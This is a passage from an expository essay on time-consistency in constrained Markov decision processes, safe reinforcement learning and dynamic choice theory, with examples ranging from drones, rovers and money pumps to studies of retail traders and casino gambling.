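maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here c is the cost of an action, d is the limit, and both averages are taken from the start. If losing the drone costs 1, everything else costs 0 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the chance of losing the drone. Bellman's principle holds for expected reward alone and for expected cost alone, but it can fail when the goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit.

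A plan can break the limit even when a safer action is available. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Rocky ground does 10 units of damage, and expected damage must not exceed 5. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has an even chance of being rocky, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. Expected damage in tunnel A is 8 if the sensor detects rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the best plan takes tunnel A whatever the reading. Half the time, the rover therefore enters tunnel A with an expected damage of 8, although tunnel B would have met the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

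In a simplified version, always taking tunnel A earns 12 and choosing tunnel B from the start earns 10. A rover that sets out for A but re-plans after a bad reading switches to B, and earns less on average than if it had chosen B from the start. This rover is a naive agent because it chose A based on a plan that it would not carry out.

### Haviv's counterexample

A limit on the whole plan can also make the plan too cautious for someone who reaches a later point. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy under such a limit can violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce his example with numbers.

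The process runs forever, and the expected share of time it spends in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. From the starting state x, it has an even chance of entering chain 1 or reaching state y. A chain here is a group of states that the process never leaves. Chain 1 pays nothing and is in a bad state 20% of the time. State y is the only place where the agent has a choice:

- Action a leads to chain 2, which pays $10 per step and is in a bad state at most 5% of the time.
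- Action b leads to chain 3, which pays $20 per step and is in a bad state 10% of the time.

From x, a plan that uses action b spends 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% of the time in bad states, which is over the limit, so the only acceptable plan is to take action a. But someone who started at y would choose action b, because it pays twice as much and its 10% is within the limit. An agent that started at x and reached y must give up $10 per step because of a chain it can no longer enter.

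### The same plan under a different limit

Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal at y, but for a problem with a different limit. When cost is a long-run share or a chance of failure, the new limit is:

limit at y = (original limit − risk contributed by the other branches) / chance of reaching y

In Haviv's example this gives (12.5% − 10%) / 0.5 = 5%, so only action a passes. For the drone in a storm it gives (5% − 0%) / 0.1 = 50%, so continuing to fly barely passes.

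The proof replaces the limit with a penalty for risk. With the right penalty, the plan satisfies the same Bellman equation at every state it can reach. For the drone, any penalty between 100 and about 133 per lost drone works. At 120, flying low in calm weather gains 10 in data but adds 12 in expected penalty, so the drone flies high. Flying on in a storm gains 40 over turning back but adds only 36 in expected penalty, so the drone flies on. An agent with this penalty therefore has a time-consistent plan, the same one that the 5% limit produced.

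The modified limit lets a supervisor check that the drone is still following the plan the owner approved. It is a weaker reason to approve flying on now, because the 50% figure comes entirely from calm flights, and this drone is not on one. Chong and colleagues suspect that their answer would not satisfy Haviv either. They quote the mathematician Alexander Shapiro's requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios already known to be impossible.

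The modified limit also gets looser as the bad state gets rarer. If only one flight in twenty met a storm, the limit in a storm would be 100%, so it would rule nothing out. The limit also depends on the original forecast being accurate. If storms actually occur on 20% of flights, the same plan loses 10% of the drones, and a supervisor watching one flight cannot detect this.

Whether the supervisor should accept the modified limit depends on whom the original limit was meant to protect. An owner with 1,000 flights loses about 50 drones, as agreed. But a crash could hurt people below. Those under the storm face a 50% chance of a crash, and calm flights elsewhere don't make them safer. To protect them, the limit has to apply when the drone acts.

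### Limits on what a decision can change

Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to each path separately. The share of time in bad states must be at most 12.5% with probability one, and a plan that meets this limit at the start also meets it at every state it can reach. But no plan in his example meets the limit, because half of all paths end in chain 1, where the share is 20%.

Chong and colleagues argue that a limit should cover only the consequences of decisions. The agent at y cannot control whether the process enters chain 1, so they would apply the limit only to chains 2 and 3. Action b is then the best choice whether the agent plans from x or from y. But the whole process then spends 15% of its time in bad states, so this remedy does not work if the total must stay below 12.5%.

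### Carrying the unspent budget

Another remedy adds the remaining budget to the state, a form of state augmentation. Ho and colleagues require that, at every point, the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come stays within the original limit. The remaining budget d then changes as follows:

dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − cₜ) / γ

When the rover gets a bad sensor reading, it has not yet done any damage, so its budget is still 5. Tunnel A has expected damage of 8, so the rover must take tunnel B. Ho and colleagues proved that the best policies under this rule satisfy Bellman's principle.

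This suits quantities that build up, such as wheel damage or spending, but it doesn't count bad luck against the budget. A drone that has just met a storm hasn't used any of its budget, so it still has 5%, and both actions would exceed that.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, instead divide the budget among the possible next states in advance. They call each share the "risk-to-go". When the objective and the limit are both ordinary averages, their Bellman equation can be written as:

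V(x, r) = max over a and r′ of { reward(x, a) + E[ V(x′, r′(x′)) ] }, where cost(x, a) + E[ r′(x′) ] ≤ r

At each step the agent chooses an action a and a budget r′ for every possible next state, and the average of those budgets must not exceed the remaining budget. The drone's plan assigns 50% to storms and nothing to calm weather. The plan is time-consistent because the drone still has its 50% budget when it enters a storm. Tracking budgets makes the calculation harder, since the planner needs a value for every combination of state and budget.

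Chow and Pavone test the method on "squander or save", an example based on one by Chong and colleagues. In it, someone has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and wants no more than a 30% chance of going broke.

| Result | Choice | Satisfaction | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (10%) | Squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win (10%) | Save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose (90%) | Squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose (90%) | Save | 10 | 20% |

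They report that the best plan is to save in both cases, for an average satisfaction of 12, but their own figures allow a better one. Squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives a 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28% chance of going broke, which is within the limit, and an average satisfaction of 14. Solved correctly, the equation gives the winner a budget of 100%. Carrying the budget forward makes this plan time-consistent, but the winner still squanders everything, which is the behaviour that made the example look unreasonable.

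### Imposing the limit afresh

A supervisor who wants every action to be acceptable when it is taken can require the limit to hold again from each new point. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies this rule, which requires the expected cost from any point the agent can reach to stay below a threshold set for the current state. The paper gives the example of a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. The risk must be low from that point on, not just on average since the robot was switched on.

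If the threshold is 5% everywhere, the drone can never take off, because every flight might meet a storm and no action in a storm meets that threshold. The owner could set the threshold for storms at 20%, which forces the drone to turn back. If the rest of the plan stays the same, the drone is lost on 2% of flights and the data is worth 96 on average. But a planner who foresees the rule can use the 3% left under the overall 5% limit by flying low on a third of calm flights, which raises the average to 99. The owner then loses about 50 drones in 1,000 flights, 20 in storms and 30 in calm weather, so the rule protects people under the storm but doesn't change the total number of crashes.

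Limits at each state also make the agent's history matter. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two states. An agent that came from state 2 may take the action, but one that came from state 1 may not, because the limit in state 1 applies to all later costs. A policy that depends only on the current state must never take the action, so it earns nothing. An agent that considered only the limit in state 3 would take the action in both cases. Limits at each state keep the plan acceptable at every point, but it may still stop being the best plan for the remaining steps.

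Finding even an approximately optimal policy among those that depend only on the current state is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. Policies that depend on history are easier to compute. Gan and Mandal's algorithm computes which combinations of future reward and cost are achievable from each state. The agent keeps one such combination as a target and updates it after every step, instead of storing its whole history. The resulting policy comes as close to the best reward as the user chooses, but it may exceed each limit by a small amount that the user also sets.

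Bank regulation uses fresh limits too. Cohen and Elliott note that the Basel II accords measured market risk over the next ten days, a window that moves forward as time passes. They add that the moving window creates inconsistencies even if the risk measure itself is time-consistent.

### Programs that learn with a safety budget

Recent work in safe reinforcement learning often includes the remaining budget in the state. An earlier method, Sauté RL, gives the agent its normal reward while any budget remains and an infinite penalty once it exceeds the budget. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses a similar budget while a language model writes a reply, subtracting the safety cost of each piece of text. The aim is to stay within the limit with probability one.

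Brahmanage and Kumar train agents from recorded data, without any trial and error in the real world. Their program first learns the lowest expected cost achievable after each action, and then blocks actions for which this figure exceeds the current budget. Subtracting actual costs from the budget works if nothing is random. Otherwise an unlucky agent may find every action blocked, as the drone did. They therefore use a different update:

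new budget = lowest expected cost from the new state + (old budget − lowest expected cost after the action taken) / γ

At each step, the agent's failure budget is the lowest achievable chance of failure from its current state, plus whatever slack it had left. For the drone, the lowest achievable chance of loss at take-off is 2%, which leaves 3% of slack. In a storm the budget rises to 20% + 3% = 23%, so the drone can turn back but can't fly on. In calm weather the budget is 3%, which is too little to allow flying low. The drone is then lost on 2% of flights, although the owner allowed 5%, and the average value falls to 96. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule can be stricter than necessary, though in a small simulated grid world it earned only slightly less reward than the best possible policy.

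They also compared their method with four others on 38 simulated tasks. On the 21 robot tasks from SafetyGym, its average cost was 0.57 times the limit and its average reward, on a standardised scale, was 0.38. Three of the other methods exceeded the limit on average, including the one with the highest reward, which had a reward of 0.54 and a cost of 1.06 times the limit. The fourth had a reward of 0.36 and a cost of 0.76 times the limit. On nine driving tasks, the new method had an average reward of 0.69 and a cost of 0.81 times the limit, while no other method that stayed within the limit on average had a reward above 0.42. Costs on the robot tasks varied so widely that some runs almost certainly exceeded the limit even when the average did not.

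In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) consider an agent that runs indefinitely and must meet a limit on its long-run average cost. The state includes the agent's total violation so far, and the penalty for a further violation rises with that total up to a maximum. They proved that over T steps, both the total violation and the reward lost through learning grow at most roughly as the square root of T. Running the agent 100 times longer therefore raises the bound on total violation about tenfold and cuts the bound on the average violation per step to about a tenth. They believe theirs is the first efficient algorithm to achieve this rate under their assumptions.

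Their agent becomes more cautious after violations, but its objective never changes. It can also become less cautious, because staying well below the limit builds up a surplus, and violations carry no penalty until that surplus is gone. A supervisor who has to judge the next action in isolation would have the same objection as in the storm.

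## A mother's coin toss and whether rationality requires time-consistency

The drone's owner judged a flight in the storm partly by calm flights that could no longer happen, and the supervisor refused to. Decision theorists disagree about which of them is right. Machina's (1989) *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* gave the debate its best-known example. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than simply give it to either of them.

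She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin asks for another toss. He points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and that she is about to give Abigail the treat.

Suppose the mother scores a plan by p(1 − p), where p is Abigail's chance of getting the treat. Handing it to either child scores 0, because p is then 1 or 0. A fair toss scores 0.25, the maximum. After Abigail wins, another toss still scores 0.25 and handing over the treat still scores 0. If the mother applies the score afresh after each toss, she will keep tossing, and neither child will ever get the treat.

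Most people would tell Benjamin that he has had his chance. The same score supports this answer if p is Abigail's chance over the whole procedure. If the mother tosses again only because Benjamin lost, Abigail has to win twice, so her chance is 1/4 and the score is 0.1875. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, give this as a reason to refuse a second toss. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the winner now owns the treat.

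The figure of 1/4 assumes that the mother would have accepted a win for Benjamin. If she would have tossed again whoever won, the first toss had no effect and each child's chance is still 1/2. Whether a second toss is fair therefore depends on what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Peter Wakker's *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* examines more generally whether such decisions should affect preferences after new information arrives.

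Expected utility theory scores a plan by the average value of its outcomes. If the two outcomes are equally good, a toss between them is no better than either, so the theory has trouble explaining why the mother prefers the toss. One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully and say that Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is better than Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. This is state augmentation again, and it makes the mother's plan time-consistent. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that it works formally, but say that it arguably goes against the spirit of judging choices by their consequences. There also has to be a limit on what the descriptions include, because almost any behaviour looks consistent if the outcomes can include any fact about the past.

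Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues studied a related conflict in the laboratory in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2018). Subjects most often chose equal chances before a draw, then switched to equal outcomes once they knew the result. To test whether this was time-inconsistency, the researchers looked at whether subjects wanted to commit themselves in advance and what they chose when planning for each result. The findings strongly supported the view that the subjects who switched had a consistent standard that doesn't depend only on the consequences still to come.

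### A gamble people plan to take and then refuse

The other standard example doesn't involve fairness. Its odds are the same as in the gamble that the person who distorted probabilities planned to take and then refused. Many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this the common-ratio effect because dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives those in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because if someone values 3,000 at more than 80% of the value of 4,000, then 25% of the value of 3,000 must be more than 20% of the value of 4,000.

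A game in two stages turns these preferences into a conflict over time:

- At stage 1, the game ends with a probability of 75% and the player gets nothing.
- At stage 2, a player who is still in the game chooses between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000.

Planning to gamble gives a 20% chance (25% × 80%) of winning 4,000, and planning to take the certain money gives a 25% chance of winning 3,000. The player therefore plans to gamble, but takes the 3,000 after reaching stage 2.

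The conflict depends on two assumptions, which Bradley and Stefánsson call reduction and consequentialism. Reduction means that the player ranks plans by their overall probabilities, as if each plan were a single lottery. Consequentialism means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito shows for a closely related pair of choices that people with such preferences must give up at least one of reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency here means carrying out the plan they chose at the start.

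| Player | Plan before stage 1 | Choice at stage 2 | What the player gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gamble | 3,000 | Dynamic consistency |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gamble | Consequentialism |
| Sophisticated | 3,000 | 3,000 | Reduction |

In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky presented this game to people and asked them to choose before stage 1. They found that 78% chose the 3,000, although most people prefer the chance of 4,000 in a single lottery with the same overall odds. Many people therefore seem to violate reduction and never form the plan they would later abandon.

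### Whether lost possibilities still count

Peter Hammond argued that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. His 1988 paper, *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, models a decision as a branching tree of choices and chance events. He required an agent to behave in any later part of the tree as it would if that part were the whole problem. From this he derived two central axioms of expected utility theory. One is that the agent can rank its options in a consistent order. The other is independence, which means that if A is better than B, then a 25% chance of A is better than a 25% chance of B when the other 75% is the same in both. The common-ratio preferences violate independence.

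Lotito retells a 1968 example from Howard Raiffa that makes Hammond's view easy to accept. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball lets the player choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the player announces what they will choose if they draw a white ball, at 9:00 they draw a white ball, and at 9:05 they choose.

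Raiffa asked whether the choice at 9:05 should depend on the prize for an orange ball, and whether the announcement at 8:55 should differ from the later choice. It is hard to say yes to either. But many people's preferences over the matching single lotteries imply that they would announce the certain million if an orange ball also paid a million, and the gamble if it paid nothing. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox.

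Machina replied that Hammond's requirement is wrong for people who don't value each branch of the future separately. For them, a risk they have already faced is gone because they have "consumed" it, which doesn't make it irrelevant. Meals work in a similar way, since what someone ate for lunch can affect what they want for dinner. On this view, the player at stage 2 should still rank complete lotteries, including the 75% risk they have survived. If V is the player's ranking at the start, the value at stage 2 of a continuation Z is:

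V(nothing, 75%; Z, 25%)

This is the ranking that favoured the gamble before stage 1, so the player now gambles as planned.

The formula lets the player be consistent, but it would do the same for a player with any ranking. The investor who penalised variance could use it to justify betting after a loss. Machina's reply shows that such an investor need not be inconsistent, but it doesn't settle whether the investor still has a good reason to bet.

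Bradley and Stefánsson answer that question differently for the mother and the gambler. The mother wanted both children to have a chance, and the toss gave them one. Ignoring the result would take that benefit away, so she has a reason to keep her plan and to reject consequentialism. Now suppose there are three children, and a coin toss between two of them slightly reduces the size of the treat. After the toss, giving a whole treat to the third child would do a little more good, but Bradley and Stefánsson think the mother should still honour the result.

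The gambler's case is different because it is about avoiding risk or regret. Taking the 3,000 at stage 2 removes both, even though the player has already survived the risk of the game ending early. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss the Allais paradox, but their reasoning applies here too. The player should plan from the start to take the 3,000, because choosing after learning the result of stage 1 is not the same as choosing a single lottery beforehand. Judging each example by whether the reason for the original plan still holds seems more convincing than treating both alike.

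### Resolve, foresight and whole policies

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen defended resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where a fresh comparison would favour something else. It doesn't need anything external to bind it, such as a penalty arranged for its future self. Lotito considers this substantially equivalent to Machina's approach, though McClennen formalised it differently.

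McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds. Suppose someone offers, before stage 1, to lock the player into the gamble for a fee of 10. A sophisticated player pays because they still prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 when the offer is made, and they know that they would otherwise take the 3,000 later. A resolute player takes the same gamble without paying the fee, and so ends up 10 better off whatever happens.

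Defenders of sophisticated choice reply that gambling without the fee was never a real option for someone who would take the 3,000 at stage 2. Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict illustrates the point. This person would most like to try a drug and then stop, but knows that trying it will make them addicted. A naive person tries it and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person never starts. A resolute person tries it and stops, but few people could count on doing that. Resolute choice is more plausible for the mother, who can foresee that the toss will give her a reason to keep her plan. Bradley and Stefánsson class her reasoning as "wise choice", Wlodek Rabinowicz's name for a mixture of foresight and resolve.

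Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent works out which complete policy would have been best before it learned anything, and then does what that policy prescribes. Unlike a resolute agent, it doesn't need to have made a plan, so it would follow the best policy even if it started thinking about the problem only halfway through.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle from the same year shows how learning something can make people abandon a good policy. A coin toss decides whether 18 of 20 people wake up in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, or the other way round. An experimenter offers the people in green rooms a deal that pays each of them $1 and takes $3 from each person in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if everyone in a green room agrees, and all 20 people care only about the group's total payoff.

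Before the toss, accepting is worth 0.5 × (18 − 6) + 0.5 × (2 − 54) = −20 dollars on average, so they agree to refuse. Someone who then wakes up in a green room thinks there is a 90% chance that 18 rooms are green. Accepting now seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = 5.60 dollars, so everyone in a green room accepts. An updateless agent keeps refusing and avoids that average loss. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* is more sceptical that the puzzle shows a fault in standard decision theory.

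Resolute and updateless agents need a starting point, and the theories don't always make clear which one to use. The portfolio investor, for example, would have set a lower target if they had started a year later, after a loss. The mother has the same difficulty if Benjamin also lost the previous three tosses. If she cares about fairness over the whole year, a fair coin today may not be the best policy.

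### The money-pump argument

The main argument against inconsistent preferences is that they let other people take your money. The original version concerned circular preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. He starts with C and 100 dollars and pays 1 dollar each time he swaps his computer for one he prefers. After three swaps, he has C again and 97 dollars.

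The common-ratio player is vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose the player starts with a contract to take the 3,000 at stage 2. Before stage 1, a trader offers to replace it with the gamble for a fee of 10, and the player accepts. At stage 2, the player pays the trader another 10 to change it back.

| Response to the trader | Game ends at stage 1 | Player reaches stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 3,000 |
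| Accept both offers | −10 | 2,980 |

Accepting leaves the player worse off in every case. The argument that these preferences are irrational has five premises:

1. The player has the common-ratio preferences, each strong enough to be worth paying 10 for.
2. The player ranks plans by their overall probabilities, as reduction requires.
3. At stage 2, the player ignores the risk already survived, as consequentialism requires.
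4. The player accepts the first offer without allowing for the second.
5. Rational people never follow a course that leaves them worse off in every case than another course they could have followed.

Hammond keeps reduction and consequentialism and concludes that rational people can't have the preferences in the first premise. Machina and McClennen reject the third premise, so their player keeps the gamble and refuses the second offer. An updateless agent also rejects the third premise. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, McClennen questioned reduction as well. Bradley and Stefánsson reject reduction for the gambler. A sophisticated player rejects the fourth premise and turns down the first offer because the second would follow.

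Despite their foresight, the sophisticated player who paid 10 to be locked into the gamble is also worse off in every case than someone who gambled for free. Whether this is irrational depends on the last premise, and on whether a plan counts as one the player "could have followed" even if they would not have carried it out. McClennen thinks such a plan counts, but defenders of sophisticated choice disagree.

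Newer versions of the argument are meant to be harder to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some money pumps work even on people with circular preferences who foresee every offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including independence. He also argues against resolute choice, which he needs to do because an agent that sticks to its first plan can avoid these traps. In a 2022 paper, Hammond restated his own case in terms of avoiding consequences that one can predict one will regret.

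The argument works well against naive players, but few people defend naive choice as rational. Against other players, it depends on a premise they reject, so it doesn't settle whether someone should change their preferences, stick to a plan or choose only plans they will carry out.

### Rules that depend on past losses

Suppose two traders each have 80. One is down from a peak of 100, and the other is up from 60. They have the same beliefs and can make the same investments, but a rule to stop trading after a 20% fall from the peak stops only the first. Someone who accepts consequentialism can act differently in the two positions only if the positions lead to different futures. If the firm will close the first trader's account, the futures differ, and a consequentialist can consistently obey the rule. If the first trader has merely resolved to stop, the resolution alone doesn't change what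 can happen next, so a consequentialist has no reason to keep it.

On Machina's view, a past loss can affect what the trader should do next, but only in the way that the trader's original ranking of plans implied. That ranking can favour taking more risk after a loss, as it did for the investor who penalised variance, so having lost money is not a general reason to stop.

A promise can provide that reason. If clients invested because the trader promised to stop after a 20% fall, they still have a claim to have the promise kept after the fall, much as Abigail has a claim to the treat after winning the toss. A trader who resolved to stop only to avoid anxiety has a weaker reason to keep the resolution if the anxiety never comes.

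The money-pump argument applies most directly to someone whose objective changes at the trigger without their foreseeing it. An example is the bettor who maximised expected winnings until the third straight loss and then cared only about avoiding further losses. The strategy wins 54% of the time, so the first three bets all lose with a probability of 9.7%. Before the first bet, a contract to stake 100 on the fourth bet if the first three lose is worth 0.097 × 8, or about 0.78, and the bettor pays 0.50 for it. After three losses, the bettor pays another 1 to get out of the contract. The bettor therefore loses 1.50 if the first three bets lose and 0.50 otherwise, and gains nothing in either case.

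A bettor who foresees the change of objective would refuse the contract. A bettor who knows that the bookmaker will block the fourth bet would also refuse, because the contract could never pay out. These two and the bettor who doesn't foresee the change all stop after the third loss, but only the last pays for a bet that never takes place.

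## Retail traders who plan to stop after losses and then carry on

Many people who trade currencies with their own money plan to accept only a small loss, then allow a larger one when the price moves against them. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared such plans with later behaviour, using records from an online brokerage and a series of experiments. The detailed figures here come from the study's 2023 working-paper version.

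The brokerage made its customers set two limits whenever they opened a trade. A stop-loss order closes the trade once the loss reaches a chosen size, and a take-profit order does the same for a gain. Customers could later move either limit or close the trade by hand, and the brokerage recorded what they did. The data cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries and about 15.6 million trades between June 2013 and August 2015. Most of the trades were bets on exchange rates. The median trade used 100 times leverage, so a price move of 0.1% changed the trader's stake by 10%.

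Heimer and colleagues call a plan "loss-exit" if the loss limit is closer to the opening price than the gain limit, and "gain-exit" if the gain limit is closer. Loss-exit was the most common type of plan for 46% of traders, and gain-exit for 32%. The other 22% mostly kept the two limits at equal distances, which was the brokerage's default. Traders' plans therefore leaned only modestly towards leaving early after losses.

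When a trade was losing, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, an action nearly 20 percentage points more common than the next. When a trade was winning, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. Trades that began with a loss-exit plan followed almost the same pattern. After allowing for leverage, the median trade opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points larger than its gain limit.

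Without these changes, the traders' plans would have produced a positively skewed distribution, with many small losses and a few large gains. The actual results had a strong negative skew, with fewer than 40% of trades losing money but those losses much larger than the gains. Economists call the habit of selling winners sooner than losers the disposition effect, and these records suggest that many people who show it had planned to do the opposite.

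### The same reversal with known odds

In the main experiment, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents at even odds of doubling or losing it. One group could make a single bet. A second group could make up to 26 bets, seeing each result and stopping whenever they liked. A third group could also make up to 26 bets, but first set a gain limit and a loss limit that they could not change after starting. Among those who started, 84% chose loss-exit plans, with an average gain limit of $7.99 and an average loss limit of $4.20.

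| | Binding limits set in advance | Decisions made bet by bet |
|---|---|---|
| Took the first bet | 95% | 82% |
| Chance of betting beyond round 3: first-round winners minus first-round losers | +12 points | −27 points |
| Finished with a loss | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Finished with a gain | 39.5% | 48.1% |

The last three rows cover only people who took the first bet, and the results for binding limits come from simulations of their plans. People who decided as they went along were more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it, although the difference faded in later rounds. Because every bet was fair, no plan could change the average result. Chasing losses made both a small win and a large loss more likely.

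Being able to commit to a plan raised the share of people who took the first bet by 13 percentage points. Heimer and colleagues conclude that some people were sophisticated agents, meaning that they foresaw they would not keep to a plan. The share who took the single bet was at least 20 percentage points lower than the share who started either version with 26 bets. Telling people that no plan could change their expected winnings did not change how many started.

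A 2020 draft by Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues described two pre-registered experiments with 940 people. The 2023 version reports a larger series with 2,621 participants.

### A casino with two bets

Nicholas Barberis explained this pattern in a 2012 model of casino gambling, using cumulative prospect theory. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they had on entering the casino. Losses count for more than equal gains, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances of extreme results. The usual formulas are:

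v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Here v is the value of a result, and λ measures how much more losses count than gains. When α is below 1, each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. The weight w(p) replaces the probability p, and a lower δ means that the weights distort the probabilities more. When a plan has only one possible gain and one loss, its score is the sum of their values, each multiplied by its weight.

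Suppose a gambler can make at most two bets, each of which wins or loses 1 with equal chance. Let α be 0.9, δ be 0.5 and λ be 1.3. A 25% chance then counts as 26.8%, and a 50% chance as 35.4%.

| Plan | Final result (probability) | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Bet once | 1 (½), −1 (½) | −0.11 |
| Bet twice whatever happens | 2 (¼), 0 (½), −2 (¼) | −0.15 |
| Bet again only after a win | 2 (¼), 0 (¼), −1 (½) | +0.04 |
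| Bet again only after a loss | 1 (½), 0 (¼), −2 (¼) | −0.30 |

The gambler would refuse a single bet but starts because the plan to bet again only after a win scores above zero. After a win, stopping scores 1 and betting again scores 0.354 × 1.87, or 0.66, so the gambler stops. After a loss, stopping scores −1.3 and betting again scores −0.86, so the gambler bets again. A naive gambler therefore starts with the best plan in the table but carries out the worst. A sophisticated gambler who cannot commit to a plan stays out.

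The first win doubles the probability of finishing with 2, from 25% to 50%, but raises its weight by only about a third, so continuing looks worse than it did at the start, compared with the 1 the gambler could now keep for certain. After a loss, the 50% chance of losing 2 also counts as only 35.4%, while the certain loss of 1 from stopping counts in full. Diminishing sensitivity adds to both effects. In *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019) explain why this happens in general. The probability of an event changes as time passes, and with a nonlinear weighting function, so does the amount of distortion.

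This result depends on the gambler measuring gains and losses from the starting point. If the gambler accepted the first loss and started counting again from zero, the second bet would score −0.11 and the gambler would refuse it. Heimer and colleagues cite experiments by Imas that fit this, in which people took more risk after paper losses and less after realised losses.

A plan to stop after a loss is more attractive in a longer game. With five bets, a gambler who plans to stop at the first losing bet has a 1 in 32 chance of winning 5, but weights that chance as if it were 13%. The plan has a positive value for any λ below about 2.25, compared with about 1.41 for the two-bet plan. Barberis tried 8,000 combinations of the three parameters in the five-bet game and found that the gambler would enter in 1,813 of them.

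Heimer and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing the sequence of decisions with a single choice. They offered 148 people a sum of money, a lottery with the positive skew of earlier participants' plans, or a lottery with the negative skew of those participants' actual behaviour. About 76% chose a lottery, and 77% of those chose the positively skewed one. This fits the idea that people start a series of bets because of the distribution of outcomes their plan would produce.

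Prospect theory fitted the whole pattern better than expected utility, hyperbolic discounting or a model with probability weighting but no reference point. *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, 2023) shows that salience theory, in which outcomes that stand out get more weight, also predicts that people plan to stop after losses and that naive people may later revise those plans.

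Some versions of prospect theory make less plausible predictions. According to Huang and colleagues, Ebert and Strack showed in 2015 that, under certain assumptions, a naive gambler never stops if there is no final round. In a 2017 paper, Ebert and Strack found that a sophisticated gambler may never start. Huang and colleagues found less extreme behaviour under other assumptions about how people distort probabilities.

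### What the departures cost

In the two-bet example, the naive gambler follows a plan that scores −0.30, when staying out would have scored 0. The sophisticated gambler avoids this but misses the 0.04 available to someone who can commit.

Heimer and colleagues used simulations based on prospect theory to estimate both costs for their 26-bet game. A sophisticated person would pay up to 166% of a single stake, or 83 cents, for a way to commit. A naive person's total loss was equivalent to as much as 200% of a stake, or one dollar. In the 2020 draft, the estimated cost for a representative naive person was just over 110%. They call the newer simulations illustrative, and both sets of figures depend on the model and its parameters.

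The estimates also depend on the assumption that the original plan is the right standard, and Heimer and colleagues ran another study to support this. They let 160 people start betting without a plan and, after the first result, asked each person the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total. On average, the gain limits were 2 to 3.5 times the loss limits, whether people had just won or lost. Thinking about final totals led people back to loss-exit plans. That gives some reason to favour the plan, but the question may have encouraged people to think like planners.

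### Whether the traders had learned something

A trader who moves a stop-loss order may have a good reason. The bettor who stopped after three losses did so because each was evidence that the strategy was bad, and a currency trader may similarly see a fall in the price as evidence that it will recover.

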